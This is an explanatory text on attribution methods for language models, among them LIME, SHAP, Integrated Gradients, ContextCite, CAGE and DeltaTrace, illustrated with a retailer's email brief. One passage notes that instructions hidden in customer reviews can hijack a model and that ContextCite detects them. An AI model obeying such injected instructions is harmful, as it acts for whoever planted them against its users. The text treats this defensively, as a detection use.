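Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes many different sets of words and looks for a simple formula that fits the results. It has four steps:

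1. Create many versions of the text by removing random sets of words.
2. Run the model on each version and record the target score.
3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the target score from the words present. The coefficients are the importance scores.

With $z_i=1$ if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, LIME chooses the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise the weighted squared error:

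$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z)-\phi_0-\sum_i\phi_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D(z)$ is the distance between the altered text and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation readable, LIME also limits the number of words that can have a coefficient.

The "Hurry" example has only four versions of the brief. If the complete version has a weight of 1, those missing one phrase have 0.5 each, and the one missing both has 0.1, the best-fitting line has coefficients of 1.64 for "20% off" and 0.84 for "until Sunday". If the weight of the last version fell to zero, the coefficients would become 1.8 and 1.0, the same as leave-one-out. So the result depends on the weights, and there is no obviously correct value for $\sigma$.

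The line can't match all four versions. It predicts −0.53 for a brief with neither phrase, where the true value is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the original input, but the analyst can measure how well the line fits. Even a good fit can't explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an image model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of important patches could explain because the tone covers the whole picture.

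LIME may also give different coefficients when it is run on another random set of versions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook this uncertainty. The running time depends on how many versions the analyst tries. With 5,000 versions, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

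LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who saw only the accuracy would probably have trusted the classifier.

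### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a jointly earned profit among the people who earned it. Applied to a model, it adds the features one by one, records how much each raises the target score on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. With two phrases there are two orders:

| Order | "20% off" adds | "until Sunday" adds |
|---|---|---|
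| "20% off" first | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "until Sunday" first | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The Shapley values add up to 2.0, the full effect of the two phrases.

Leave-one-out gave 1.8 and 1.0 because the phrases interact. Separately they contribute 1.0 and 0.2, but together they contribute 2.0, so 0.8 depends on both being present. Removing either phrase removes the whole 0.8, so leave-one-out counts it twice. The Shapley value splits the 0.8 equally between the two phrases.

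Both results are correct, but they suit different purposes. If the marketer wants to know how deleting "20% off" from this brief will affect "Hurry", leave-one-out gives the right figure, a drop of 1.8, and the Shapley value of 1.4 would mislead her. Leave-one-out can't divide the total effect between the phrases, as Shapley values do. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) calculates both scores for the words of a prompt that asks a language model about flights, along with the effect of adding each word alone. Removing one price or travel time from the complete question changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value also averages in versions of the question that lack most of the other words, where a price means little.

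For any number of features $d$, with $N$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the target score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The brackets contain the effect of adding $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With two phrases, the fraction is one half for both terms.

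Shapley proved that no other rule has all of these properties:

- The scores add up to the total.
- Two features with the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- A feature that never changes the target score gets zero.
- If a target score is the sum of two others, so are its importance scores.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used a related proof to recommend Shapley values for explaining models, under the name SHAP. One of their conditions, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They point out that LIME's usual weights can violate both consistency and completeness.

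Computing exact Shapley values is rarely practical. A brief split into ten phrases requires 1,024 versions, one split into 20 requires about a million, and one of 50 tokens requires about $10^{15}$ if every token counts as a feature. The simplest shortcut is to draw random orders of the features. For each order, the software starts with no features and adds them one at a time, which takes about 50 runs for 50 tokens. It then averages the changes from adding each feature across all the orders. With 200 orders, this takes about 10,000 runs. Halving the error typically takes four times as many orders.

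Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a weighted linear fit like LIME's. It forces the line to match the target score exactly for the complete input and for the baseline, and weights every other version by the number of features it contains:

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

With ten phrases, a version with one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a version with five has a weight of about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit includes every version. In practice the software uses only a sample of the versions, so the results are estimates. Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling random orders to reach similar accuracy. Other variants save time by using the structure of a particular kind of model, including a fast exact method for decision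 trees.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values often look like two versions of the same idea. Suppose the marketer could increase each phrase's strength gradually from 0 to 1, and the target score for strengths $a$ and $b$ were $a+0.2b+0.8ab$, which matches the table for "Hurry". Integrated Gradients would then give 1.4 and 0.6, the same as the Shapley values. Gradient-times-input would give 1.8 and 1.0, the same as leave-one-out.

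Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is always the smaller on the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because the score stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

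### What replaces a missing word

All of these calculations except the plain gradient compare the input with an alternative, and the result depends on which alternative is used. Suppose the marketer tests whether the deadline matters by deleting "until Sunday" from the brief, and the score for "Hurry" falls by 1.0. To test whether it matters that the deadline is Sunday, she could replace the phrase with "until Friday". The score might then fall by only 0.1, because the email still has a deadline.

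A feature can also get no credit because the baseline already contains it. If the retailer's standard brief always contains "20% off", and the marketer uses that brief as her baseline, her prompt differs from it only in "until Sunday". That phrase gets all the credit, 1.0, and "20% off" gets zero, although its Shapley value was 1.4 when the baseline contained neither phrase. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a score that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both to 0, each gets half the credit, but if it sets the first to 1 and the second to 0, the second gets all of it. They also cite a study in which changing from one common baseline to another reversed the sign of most features' Integrated Gradients scores, for the same model and input.

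For text, analysts usually choose one of these:

- **Deletion** is easy to understand, but it shifts the words that follow and can break the grammar.
- **A placeholder**, such as a mask or padding token, keeps every other word in position. The model may still react to it.
- **A vector of zeros** takes the place of the embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because, in their account, training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They concede that it doesn't correspond to any valid text.
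- **Typical text** replaces the missing part with material from other inputs. Averaging over many such replacements makes the score less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but usually costs more.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a target score near zero, so that the importance scores reflect the input rather than the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares baselines made of mask tokens and padding tokens. For texts of 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 with mask tokens and 0.69 with padding tokens. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so even mask tokens aren't a neutral baseline at every length.

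Most text generators have no mask token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* suggests using padding for models such as GPT-2, but Madsen and colleagues argue that generators that write one token at a time never learned to treat padding or a zero vector as missing information. Their own model learned by filling in masked tokens, so it is used to seeing masks in place of missing text. For an ordinary generator, the retailer would have to try several baselines and check whether the words keep the same ranking.

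The word combinations used to calculate Shapley values can be as unnatural as the baseline. Ana's brief is still readable with one phrase missing, but some versions have only a few scattered words left. The model seldom saw such fragments in training, and its response to them may have little to do with how it handles a real brief. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort Shapley values. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with text, because the points between a baseline and a word's embedding generally don't correspond to any word. Using whole phrases as features produces fewer fragments but changes the result, since positive and negative effects within a phrase can cancel out.

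### True to the model or true to the data

Replacing a missing feature with typical values raises another question when features are linked. Suppose a model ignores age and gives the word "run" a target score of 1 for customers who bought running shoes and 0 for everyone else. Half of all customers bought running shoes, but 80% of customers in their thirties did. Ana is 34 and bought the shoes, so her score is 1, compared with an average of 0.5.

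One way to calculate a Shapley value is to treat the features as independent. When Ana's purchase counts as unknown, the software fills it in with purchases from customers of any age. Knowing that Ana is 34 then leaves the expected score at 0.5, so age gets a value of zero and the shoes get 0.5.

The alternative is to keep the link, and fill in the missing purchase only from customers in their thirties. Knowing Ana's age now raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8:

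| Known about Ana | Expected score, link broken | Expected score, link kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Age only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Shoes only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders in the last column gives age a Shapley value of 0.15 and the shoes 0.35. Age gets credit, although the model never uses it, because age changes the expected score when the link remains. The result is therefore consistent with Shapley's proof.

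Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, but body mass index received a substantial score when they preserved the correlations between features, because it is correlated with the model's inputs.

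Chen and colleagues argue that whether to break the links between features depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a particular model does should break them, which they call being true to the model. They tested this on a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The ranking with broken links reduced the predicted risk far more, because some of the features changed under the other ranking had little or no effect on the model.

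"True to the Model or True to the Data?" reports that keeping the links between related inputs when computing importance scores worked better when the model was only a means of learning about the world, an aim described as being true to the data. The test used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A model that relies on only a few inputs may pick one of several related genes almost arbitrarily, so spreading the credit over related genes recovered more of the 40 that mattered.

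All of these models were linear and worked with tables of numbers, but the distinction applies to Ana's complaint too. If she asks whether the model used her age, the analyst should break the link. If the firm wants to know whether its emails differ by age because people of different ages buy different things, keeping the link can reveal this. Breaking links creates implausible customers or sentences, whereas keeping them requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. For text, that could mean using another language model to fill the gaps with likely words, and its errors would affect the scores. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the links kept, but to make the calculation practical they often treat the features as independent, which breaks the links.

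*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise that uses knowledge of why the features are linked. If being in their thirties leads people to buy running shoes, age gets credit for that effect. If some third factor explains both, the scores are the same as when the links are broken. The retailer would need to know which is true and can't learn this from the model.

### Access, cost and guarantees

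For a linear model, most of these methods give the same scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, measured from the same baseline, both reduce to each input's weight times its difference from the baseline. So do leave-one-out and Shapley values computed with the links between inputs broken. Generative models are not linear, so the methods can legitimately score the same input differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if both use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature.

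Access may settle the choice before any of this matters. Gradients require the model's parameters, which a retailer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The other methods only need the target score for altered briefs, provided the supplier reports the probabilities. The table assumes a brief of 50 tokens, with each token as a feature:

| Method | Access needed | Model runs | Guarantee |
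|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | Parameters | 1, forwards and backwards | Scores add up only if the model is linear |
| Integrated Gradients | Parameters | Usually 20 to 300, forwards and backwards | Scores add up if the target score changes smoothly and there are enough steps |
| Leave-one-out | Target score | 51 | Exact effect of each single removal, but scores need not add up |
| LIME | Target score | Chosen by the analyst, for example 5,000 | None, but the analyst can measure the fit |
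| Shapley value, exact | Target score | About $10^{15}$ | All four of Shapley's properties |
| Shapley value, 200 random orders | Target score | About 10,000 | Scores add up, but each is an estimate |

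## Applying importance scores to generated text

All the feature-importance methods described so far explain a single number. A spam filter outputs one, but a language model that writes "Ana, your next run is 20% off until Sunday" assigns a probability to every token, so a marketer who wants to explain the message has to choose which number to explain. She also has to decide how to treat the text already generated. When the model predicts "run", its input includes "Ana, your next", so a method that scores the whole input will give those words part of the credit.

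### Five choices behind each score

Nguyen, who works at Guide Labs, turns these decisions into a checklist called the Attribution Contract. It lists five things an analyst should state along with the scores. For Ana's line, three reasonable questions lead to different entries:

| | Which words helped to predict "run"? | Which words of the brief helped, given "Ana, your next"? | Which words of the brief led to the whole line? |
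|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | Log-probability of "run" | Log-probability of "run" | Sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens in the line |
| What stays fixed | Nothing | "Ana, your next" | The whole line |
| Output explained | "run" | "run" | The whole line |
| Generation process | One token at a time | One token at a time | One token at a time |
| Features that can receive credit | The brief and "Ana, your next" | The brief | The brief |

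Fixed words remain in the model's input, but they get no score because the method doesn't alter them. Leave-one-out never deletes them, and Integrated Gradients never moves them towards the baseline.

The deadline in the brief could score near zero for the word "run" but high for the whole line, which ends with "until Sunday". If Ana complains that the firm used her age, the firm should score only the words in the brief, because a chart that splits credit between "34" and the generated words "Ana, your next" is little help. A developer who wants to know why the model keeps writing "run" after "your next" would score the generated words too.

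The generation process matters because a diffusion model has no next token. If such a model completes "The capital of France is", Nguyen suggests asking which refinement stage determined the answer "Paris". The analyst would disturb one stage at a time and measure how the probability of the final text changes.

The five choices also determine how to test the scores. Nguyen recommends altering only the features that can receive credit, then measuring the same target score for the original text. Letting the model write a new line from the altered brief would test something else. The contract doesn't specify which choices suit which purpose, so two analysts can follow it and still produce different charts of Ana's email.

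### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen measured how much credit the generated prefix receives in OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available text generator. The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, and Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to every token it wrote. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the importance was distributed like this:

| Part of the input | Share of importance |
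|---|---|
| Template tokens, which mark the parts of a conversation | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| System prompt, the standing instructions to the model | 10% |

Much of the importance assigned to template tokens went to the beginning-of-text marker, which acts as an attention sink. So sinks can distort importance scores as well as attention charts.

The 29% is correct as a measure of what helped the model predict each token. Reading it as evidence that the prompt had little influence is an error Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose the model offers Ana 30% off although the brief says 20%. A chart for "30" shows high scores for the preceding words, "your next run is", and low scores for the brief. The 30 may have come from "30 new styles" in an attached product list, with the preceding words scoring highly only because they make a number likely at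 that point. A marketer reading the chart might instead conclude that the model invented the figure.

To find that out, the marketer has to hold the generated words fixed and score only the brief and its attachments. The mistake matters because the chart with the prefix suggests changing how the model generates text, while the chart without it suggests a phrase she can delete.

The second chart requires recalculating the scores with the prefix fixed, and hiding the prefix in the first chart is not enough. When Nguyen recalculated them, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed. The original calculation starts Integrated Gradients from an input where both the prompt and the prefix are blank. Fixing the prefix keeps its words in the input at every step, so the prompt tokens can have different effects.

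These figures come from one method and one small model that gave short answers. The prefix's share would probably be larger in a long text, where most of the input at later steps is the model's own writing.

Generated words can also themselves affect the text that follows. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced the first token of a model's written reasoning with one that typically begins longer reasoning. The rest of the reasoning became longer, even though the other words written so far stayed the same.

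### Which number to explain

Even for a single generated token, the ranking of prompt tokens depends on the target score. Nguyen compared rankings based on the generated token's logit (its score before softmax) and its log-probability, and found a correlation of 0.57. The ranking based on probability had a correlation of 0.62 with the logit ranking and 0.47 with the log-probability ranking.

The difference arises because softmax makes each token's probability depend on the logits of all the others. If the word "sale" in the brief raised the logits of "run", "pair" and every other candidate by 1, it would get a score of 1 for the logit of "run" but 0 for its log-probability, because raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The log-probability is therefore the better choice for explaining why "run" was likely.

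To explain why the model preferred "run" to "pair", the marketer can use the difference between the two words' logits as the target score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate gradient-based scores for one token's logit, for the whole set of probabilities and for the model's uncertainty. In deletion tests on six language models, the last two kinds of score beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

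### When the scores don't add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so Integrated Gradients loses its completeness when the model switches subnetworks between the baseline and the real input. Suppose the target score rises from 0 to 2, half of it gradually and half in a jump at a switch. Gradients capture only the gradual rise, so the importance scores add up to 1 instead of 2.

On 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores typically missed the true difference by 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen restricted the model to the subnetworks it had used for the real input, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. The code gave nearly exact results on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely.

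The rankings were still informative. Nguyen deleted the highest-ranked tokens first and recorded how quickly the target score fell. The ranking beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens, and for 78% when Nguyen restored tokens instead. A ranking can be right even when the total is wrong, since halving every score would leave the order unchanged. The size of the gap also correlated only weakly with success in these tests (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for restoring). However, random order is a low standard. A retailer who wants to report that a phrase caused "40% of the effect" also needs the sum to be right.

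### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for models that answer from documents. The analyst selects a statement in the output, and the method scores each source, usually a sentence, in the text the model was given. Like LIME, ContextCite removes random sets of sources and fits a linear formula to the results, but it weights every version of the text equally. For each version, it records how probable the original statement is, keeping everything the model wrote before that statement fixed. Thirty-two versions can be enough.

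The formula predicts the logit-scaled probability, $y=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can. With $v_{is}=1$ if source $s$ is present in version $i$ and 0 if it is missing, the method chooses the coefficients $w_s$ and the constant $b$ that minimise:

$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-b-\sum_s w_s v_{is}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_s|w_s|$$

The last term is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and it sets most of them to zero. Without it, the fit would have no unique solution when there are more sources than runs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the method used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs.

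The shortcut works because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences of the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested news summaries and answers to questions, and found only a small number of input sentences whose removal at least halved or doubled a statement's probability. The shortcut might work less well for an email subject line that takes its tone from 40 sentences of brand guidelines, each with a tiny effect.

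Random removal also helps when the discount appears in both the brief and the product list, where leave-one-out gives both mentions a score of zero. Suppose the target score is 1 if at least one mention is present and 0 if both are missing. A linear fit to all four versions, without the penalty, gives each mention a score of 0.5. The fit isn't exact, since it predicts 0.25 instead of 0 when both are missing, but it shows that the discount matters.

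Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the one, three or five sources that each method ranked highest and measured how much the statement's log-probability dropped. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, averaged attention and semantic similarity. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi, and it showed the same weakness in the later tests of AT2.

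ContextCite looks for sources that caused a statement, which aren't always sources that support it. If the phrase "30 new styles" led the model to promise 30% off, a search for supporting evidence would find nothing, but ContextCite could find the phrase the model misread. If the claim came from the model's training instead, no source should get a high score.

Comparing cause and support can help catch errors. Llama-3-8B judged its own answers more accurately when given only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest than when given the whole text. ContextCite also ranked hidden malicious instructions first in more than 95% of tests. That could matter to a retailer whose model processes customer reviews, because anyone can write an instruction into a review.

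### Tracing influence through generated text

Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, which can hide the prompt's influence on the answer. Suppose that, according to the prompt, the shoes cost \$100 and Ana gets 20% off. The model first writes "The discount is \$20" and then "Ana pays \$80". After writing the first sentence, the model can calculate the price without using "20% off" again. An analyst who deletes "20% off" but keeps the reasoning may see almost no change in the probability of "\$80" and wrongly conclude that the discount did not affect the answer.

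Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with CAGE, which works on top of an existing scoring method:

1. For every generated sentence, score all earlier sentences, including those the model wrote itself.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that each generated sentence's scores add up to 1.
3. Pass the credit that generated sentences receive back to the sentences that influenced them, until all of it reaches the prompt.

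Suppose half of the credit for "The discount is \$20" goes to the price and half to "20% off". For "Ana pays \$80", 0.3 of the credit goes to the price, 0.7 to the sentence about the \$20 and none directly to "20% off". CAGE splits the 0.7 equally between the two parts of the brief, so the price ends up with $0.3+0.7\times0.5=0.65$ and "20% off" with $0.7\times0.5=0.35$.

If $A$ is the table of direct scores, with a row for each sentence and a column for each earlier sentence it draws on, the total influence along all routes is:

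$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

$A^2$ contains the routes through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ those through two, and so on. The sum ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of keeping only the direct scores for the prompt. They used five scoring methods and four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentences and measured how quickly the output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main text. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on two other tasks, which were combining facts and repeating some of the facts in the prompt.

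The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different test, which padded maths problems with irrelevant sentences and counted how many of the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit (coverage). With simple deletion as the scoring method, coverage on Qwen 3 4B rose from 0.19 to 0.44, but with Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B it fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. The test assumes that the model relied on every original sentence about equally. CAGE spreads credit along many routes, so it might score well even where the model relied mainly on one sentence.

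CAGE also loses information by dropping negative scores. For example, it can't show that forbidding the word "adventure" in the brief made that word less likely. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values would make the results unstable as they pass through many steps. Another weakness is that influence doesn't always travel along a chain. The sentence about the \$20 may depend on "20% off" for its number, while a later sentence copies only the wording of the \$20 sentence. CAGE would still give the discount credit for the later sentence.

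*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative scores by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. It runs the model on the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the words under study replaced by an end-of-text token. It then works backwards through the calculation and divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those words. At each operation it uses the actual change between the two runs instead of a gradient, which would describe a tiny change, so the scores add up to the measured difference.

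On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks under one deletion measure and on 11 under another. In tasks where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, its top-ranked tokens included 88% of the relevant text on average, compared with 77% for FlashTrace, an earlier method for reasoning models. However, these scores explain the complete response, so in the example with the shoes they would combine the brief's influence on the calculation with its influence on the final price. A long calculation could dominate the total.

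*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores how much each prompt sentence and reasoning step affects later steps. The method removes one sentence or step at a time and records how the average log-probability of every later step changes. One run per removal measures its effect on all later steps, so 10 prompt sentences and 40 steps require 50 runs plus the original. On school maths problems, the scores did 15% to 30% better in removal tests than those from an earlier method that masks sentences.

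Similar tracing seems to help with models that handle images and text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that following influence through several steps of reasoning improved faithfulness in these models.

All these methods hold the written reasoning fixed, although the model would presumably have written different reasoning if the brief had offered no discount. Wei and colleagues distinguish explaining one finished piece of reasoning from sampling new ones to see what the model would have written, which takes much more computation. Their method also does not show whether the written steps match the model's internal process.

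### Chance and cost

Scoring a fixed line avoids random variation between runs, because the model can calculate the probability of the same words under any brief. But the scores then explain only that line, which the model may have been unlikely to produce.

Measuring how the brief generally affects what the model writes requires generating many lines. Suppose 40 of 100 lines mention running when the brief includes the shoes, and 30 of 100 do when it doesn't. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the shoes had no effect. With 1,000 lines of each kind, the same ten-point difference would very rarely arise by chance.

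Long inputs take much more computation to explain, because there are more features to test and each run takes longer. If the retailer attaches 500 sentences of guidelines and product descriptions, leave-one-out needs 501 runs to explain one subject line. ContextCite needs fewer if only a handful of sentences matter. The analyst can't know this beforehand, so they should check how well the formula predicts the effects of removals that weren't used to fit it.

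Gradient-based methods scale better but require access to the model's parameters. DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one backward pass, regardless of how many words it scores. Liang and colleagues used it to process 16 examples in about 11 seconds in total on one processor. Its extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text, but the computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

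### Models that return only text

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that commercial interfaces give access to neither gradients nor attention weights. A retailer who rents a model therefore can't use DeltaTrace, or CAGE with Integrated Gradients. If the supplier also hides the model's reasoning, nobody outside the company can trace influence through that reasoning.

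ContextCite and the method by Wei and colleagues need log-probabilities but not the parameters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also requires log-probabilities, since it calculates the importance of prompt tokens from next-token probabilities. To test whether "running shoes" mattered, the retailer needs the probability of Ana's original line under a brief without the shoes. An interface that only reports probabilities for the tokens it has just written isn't enough, because the model might write another line from that brief. Before choosing a method, the retailer should therefore check whether the interface can score a text that the user supplies.

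If the interface returns only text, the analyst can change the input and compare the new output with the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) tests both log-probability and automatic measures of text similarity as target scores. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* adapts LIME to use the distance between the new output and the original as the target score, and applies this method to GPT, LLaMA and Claude models.

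These comparisons need to allow for the random variation between runs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a word with others of similar meaning, then collect many outputs for the original prompt and for each altered one. Another model turns every output into a vector, so that software can measure how far apart the outputs are in meaning. The effect of a replacement is the energy distance:

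$$E=2\times\text{average distance between the groups}-\text{average distances within each group}$$

Suppose two outputs from the same brief, whether original or altered, are 0.20 apart on average. If an original and an altered output are also 0.20 apart, $E$ is $0.40-0.20-0.20=0$, and the word had no visible effect. If they are 0.35 apart, $E$ is $0.70-0.20-0.20=0.30$. A statistical test then shows whether chance could explain a result this large. In one of the paper's examples, a person's name affected a model's legal advice, although the name should have been irrelevant.

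For a 50-word brief, with three replacements per word and 20 outputs each, the retailer would have to generate 3,020 lines. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 50 words separately could flag two or three harmless ones by chance, so the analyst should adjust for the number of tests.

Replacing words with similar ones can miss an important effect. Changing "34" to "35" might leave Ana's line as it is, while changing it to "70" would alter the line completely. Rauba and colleagues designed the method to measure sensitivity to small changes, so an auditor who suspects age discrimination should also try larger ones. Comparing meanings can also miss errors, since the model that creates the vectors may give "20% off" and "30% off" almost identical ones. Counting how often the wrong figure appears is safer for errors like that. Distances also show only that a word changed the output, not the direction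 of the change.

Rezaee and colleagues avoid repeated queries by training a separate model on many prompts and responses from the rented one. This substitute learns to distinguish real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. They then use it to train a small network that selects the prompt sentences that influenced a given part of a response. After training, they can produce explanations without querying the rented model again. But the substitute mainly learns which prompt sentences and responses often occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal. For Ana's email, it would probably select the sentence about running shoes because the line mentions a run, even if the rented model had relied on her age.

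## How importance scores are tested and where they fail

A chart that attributes Ana's subject line to "running shoes" may be wrong, and researchers can't check it directly because nobody knows how much each phrase of the brief contributed. Instead, they test importance scores indirectly: they remove the highest-scoring words and see whether the output changes, retrain the model without those words, scramble the model's parameters, or plant a feature whose role they know. Each test relies on an assumption that can fail, so a method may pass one test and fail another.

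### Removing and keeping the top words

Most checks are perturbation tests, which remove or restore the highest-ranked features and measure how the target score responds. In *ERASER*, a collection of text datasets for testing explanations, DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures that are now common. With $f(x)$ for the probability of the output given the whole input $x$, and $r$ for the top-ranked features:

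$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r\text{ alone})$$

If an explanation correctly identifies the features that drove the output, removing them should lower the output's probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should lower it very little (sufficiency close to zero).

Suppose one chart of Ana's brief ranks "running shoes" first and another ranks "34" first. With the whole brief, "run" has a probability of 0.40. The instruction to write a subject line stays in place throughout:

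| Top phrase | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "running shoes" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "34" | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The first chart does better on both measures. But comprehensiveness assumes that the information in the top phrase appears nowhere else, so, like a leave-one-out score, it can drop to zero for a correct chart if an attached order history also mentions the shoes. Sufficiency assumes that the model responds to a fragment of the brief as it would to the same words in context.

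Both measures also depend on how many features count as "top". Deletion curves avoid that choice by removing the features one at a time, highest-ranked first, and recording the probability before the first removal and after each one. With four phrases, one ranking might give 0.40, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, and another 0.40, 0.38, 0.35, 0.09 and 0.04. The first drops sooner, so the area under its curve is about 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the second. A smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts with the phrases missing and restores them in order of rank, so a larger area is better.

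Tests that remove features tend to favor methods that remove them in the same way. For example, no other method can beat leave-one-out at the first step of a deletion curve, because leave-one-out ranks first the phrase whose removal lowers the target score most.

### Damage to the input

Deleting words can change the output simply by breaking the text. Without the word "shoes", the brief describes a customer "who bought running", and the model might respond with a vaguer line. The probability of "run" then falls partly because the sentence no longer makes sense.

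The marketer can estimate this effect. Suppose the probability of "run" falls from 0.40 to 0.10 when she deletes "running shoes", and to 0.25 when she deletes equally long phrases that should be irrelevant. About half of the 0.30 drop could then be due to the gap in the text. Replacing "running shoes" with "a kettle" would avoid the gap, but it would measure the effect of changing the product rather than leaving it out.

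This damage can also make the test favor the wrong method. A method that finds the words whose removal garbles the sentence would produce a very steep deletion curve, possibly steeper than that of a method that finds the words with the relevant information. Damaged briefs, like the fragments used for Shapley values, also differ from the text the model was trained on.

Rezaee and colleagues face this problem with their substitute model, which has to judge prompts with sentences missing. During training, they can send such prompts to the rented model and use its answers to keep the substitute accurate, but the rented model still has to respond to incomplete prompts.

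### Training the model again

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining the classifier. Their test, Remove and Retrain, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an uninformative colour, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new classifier was trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels contained useful information.

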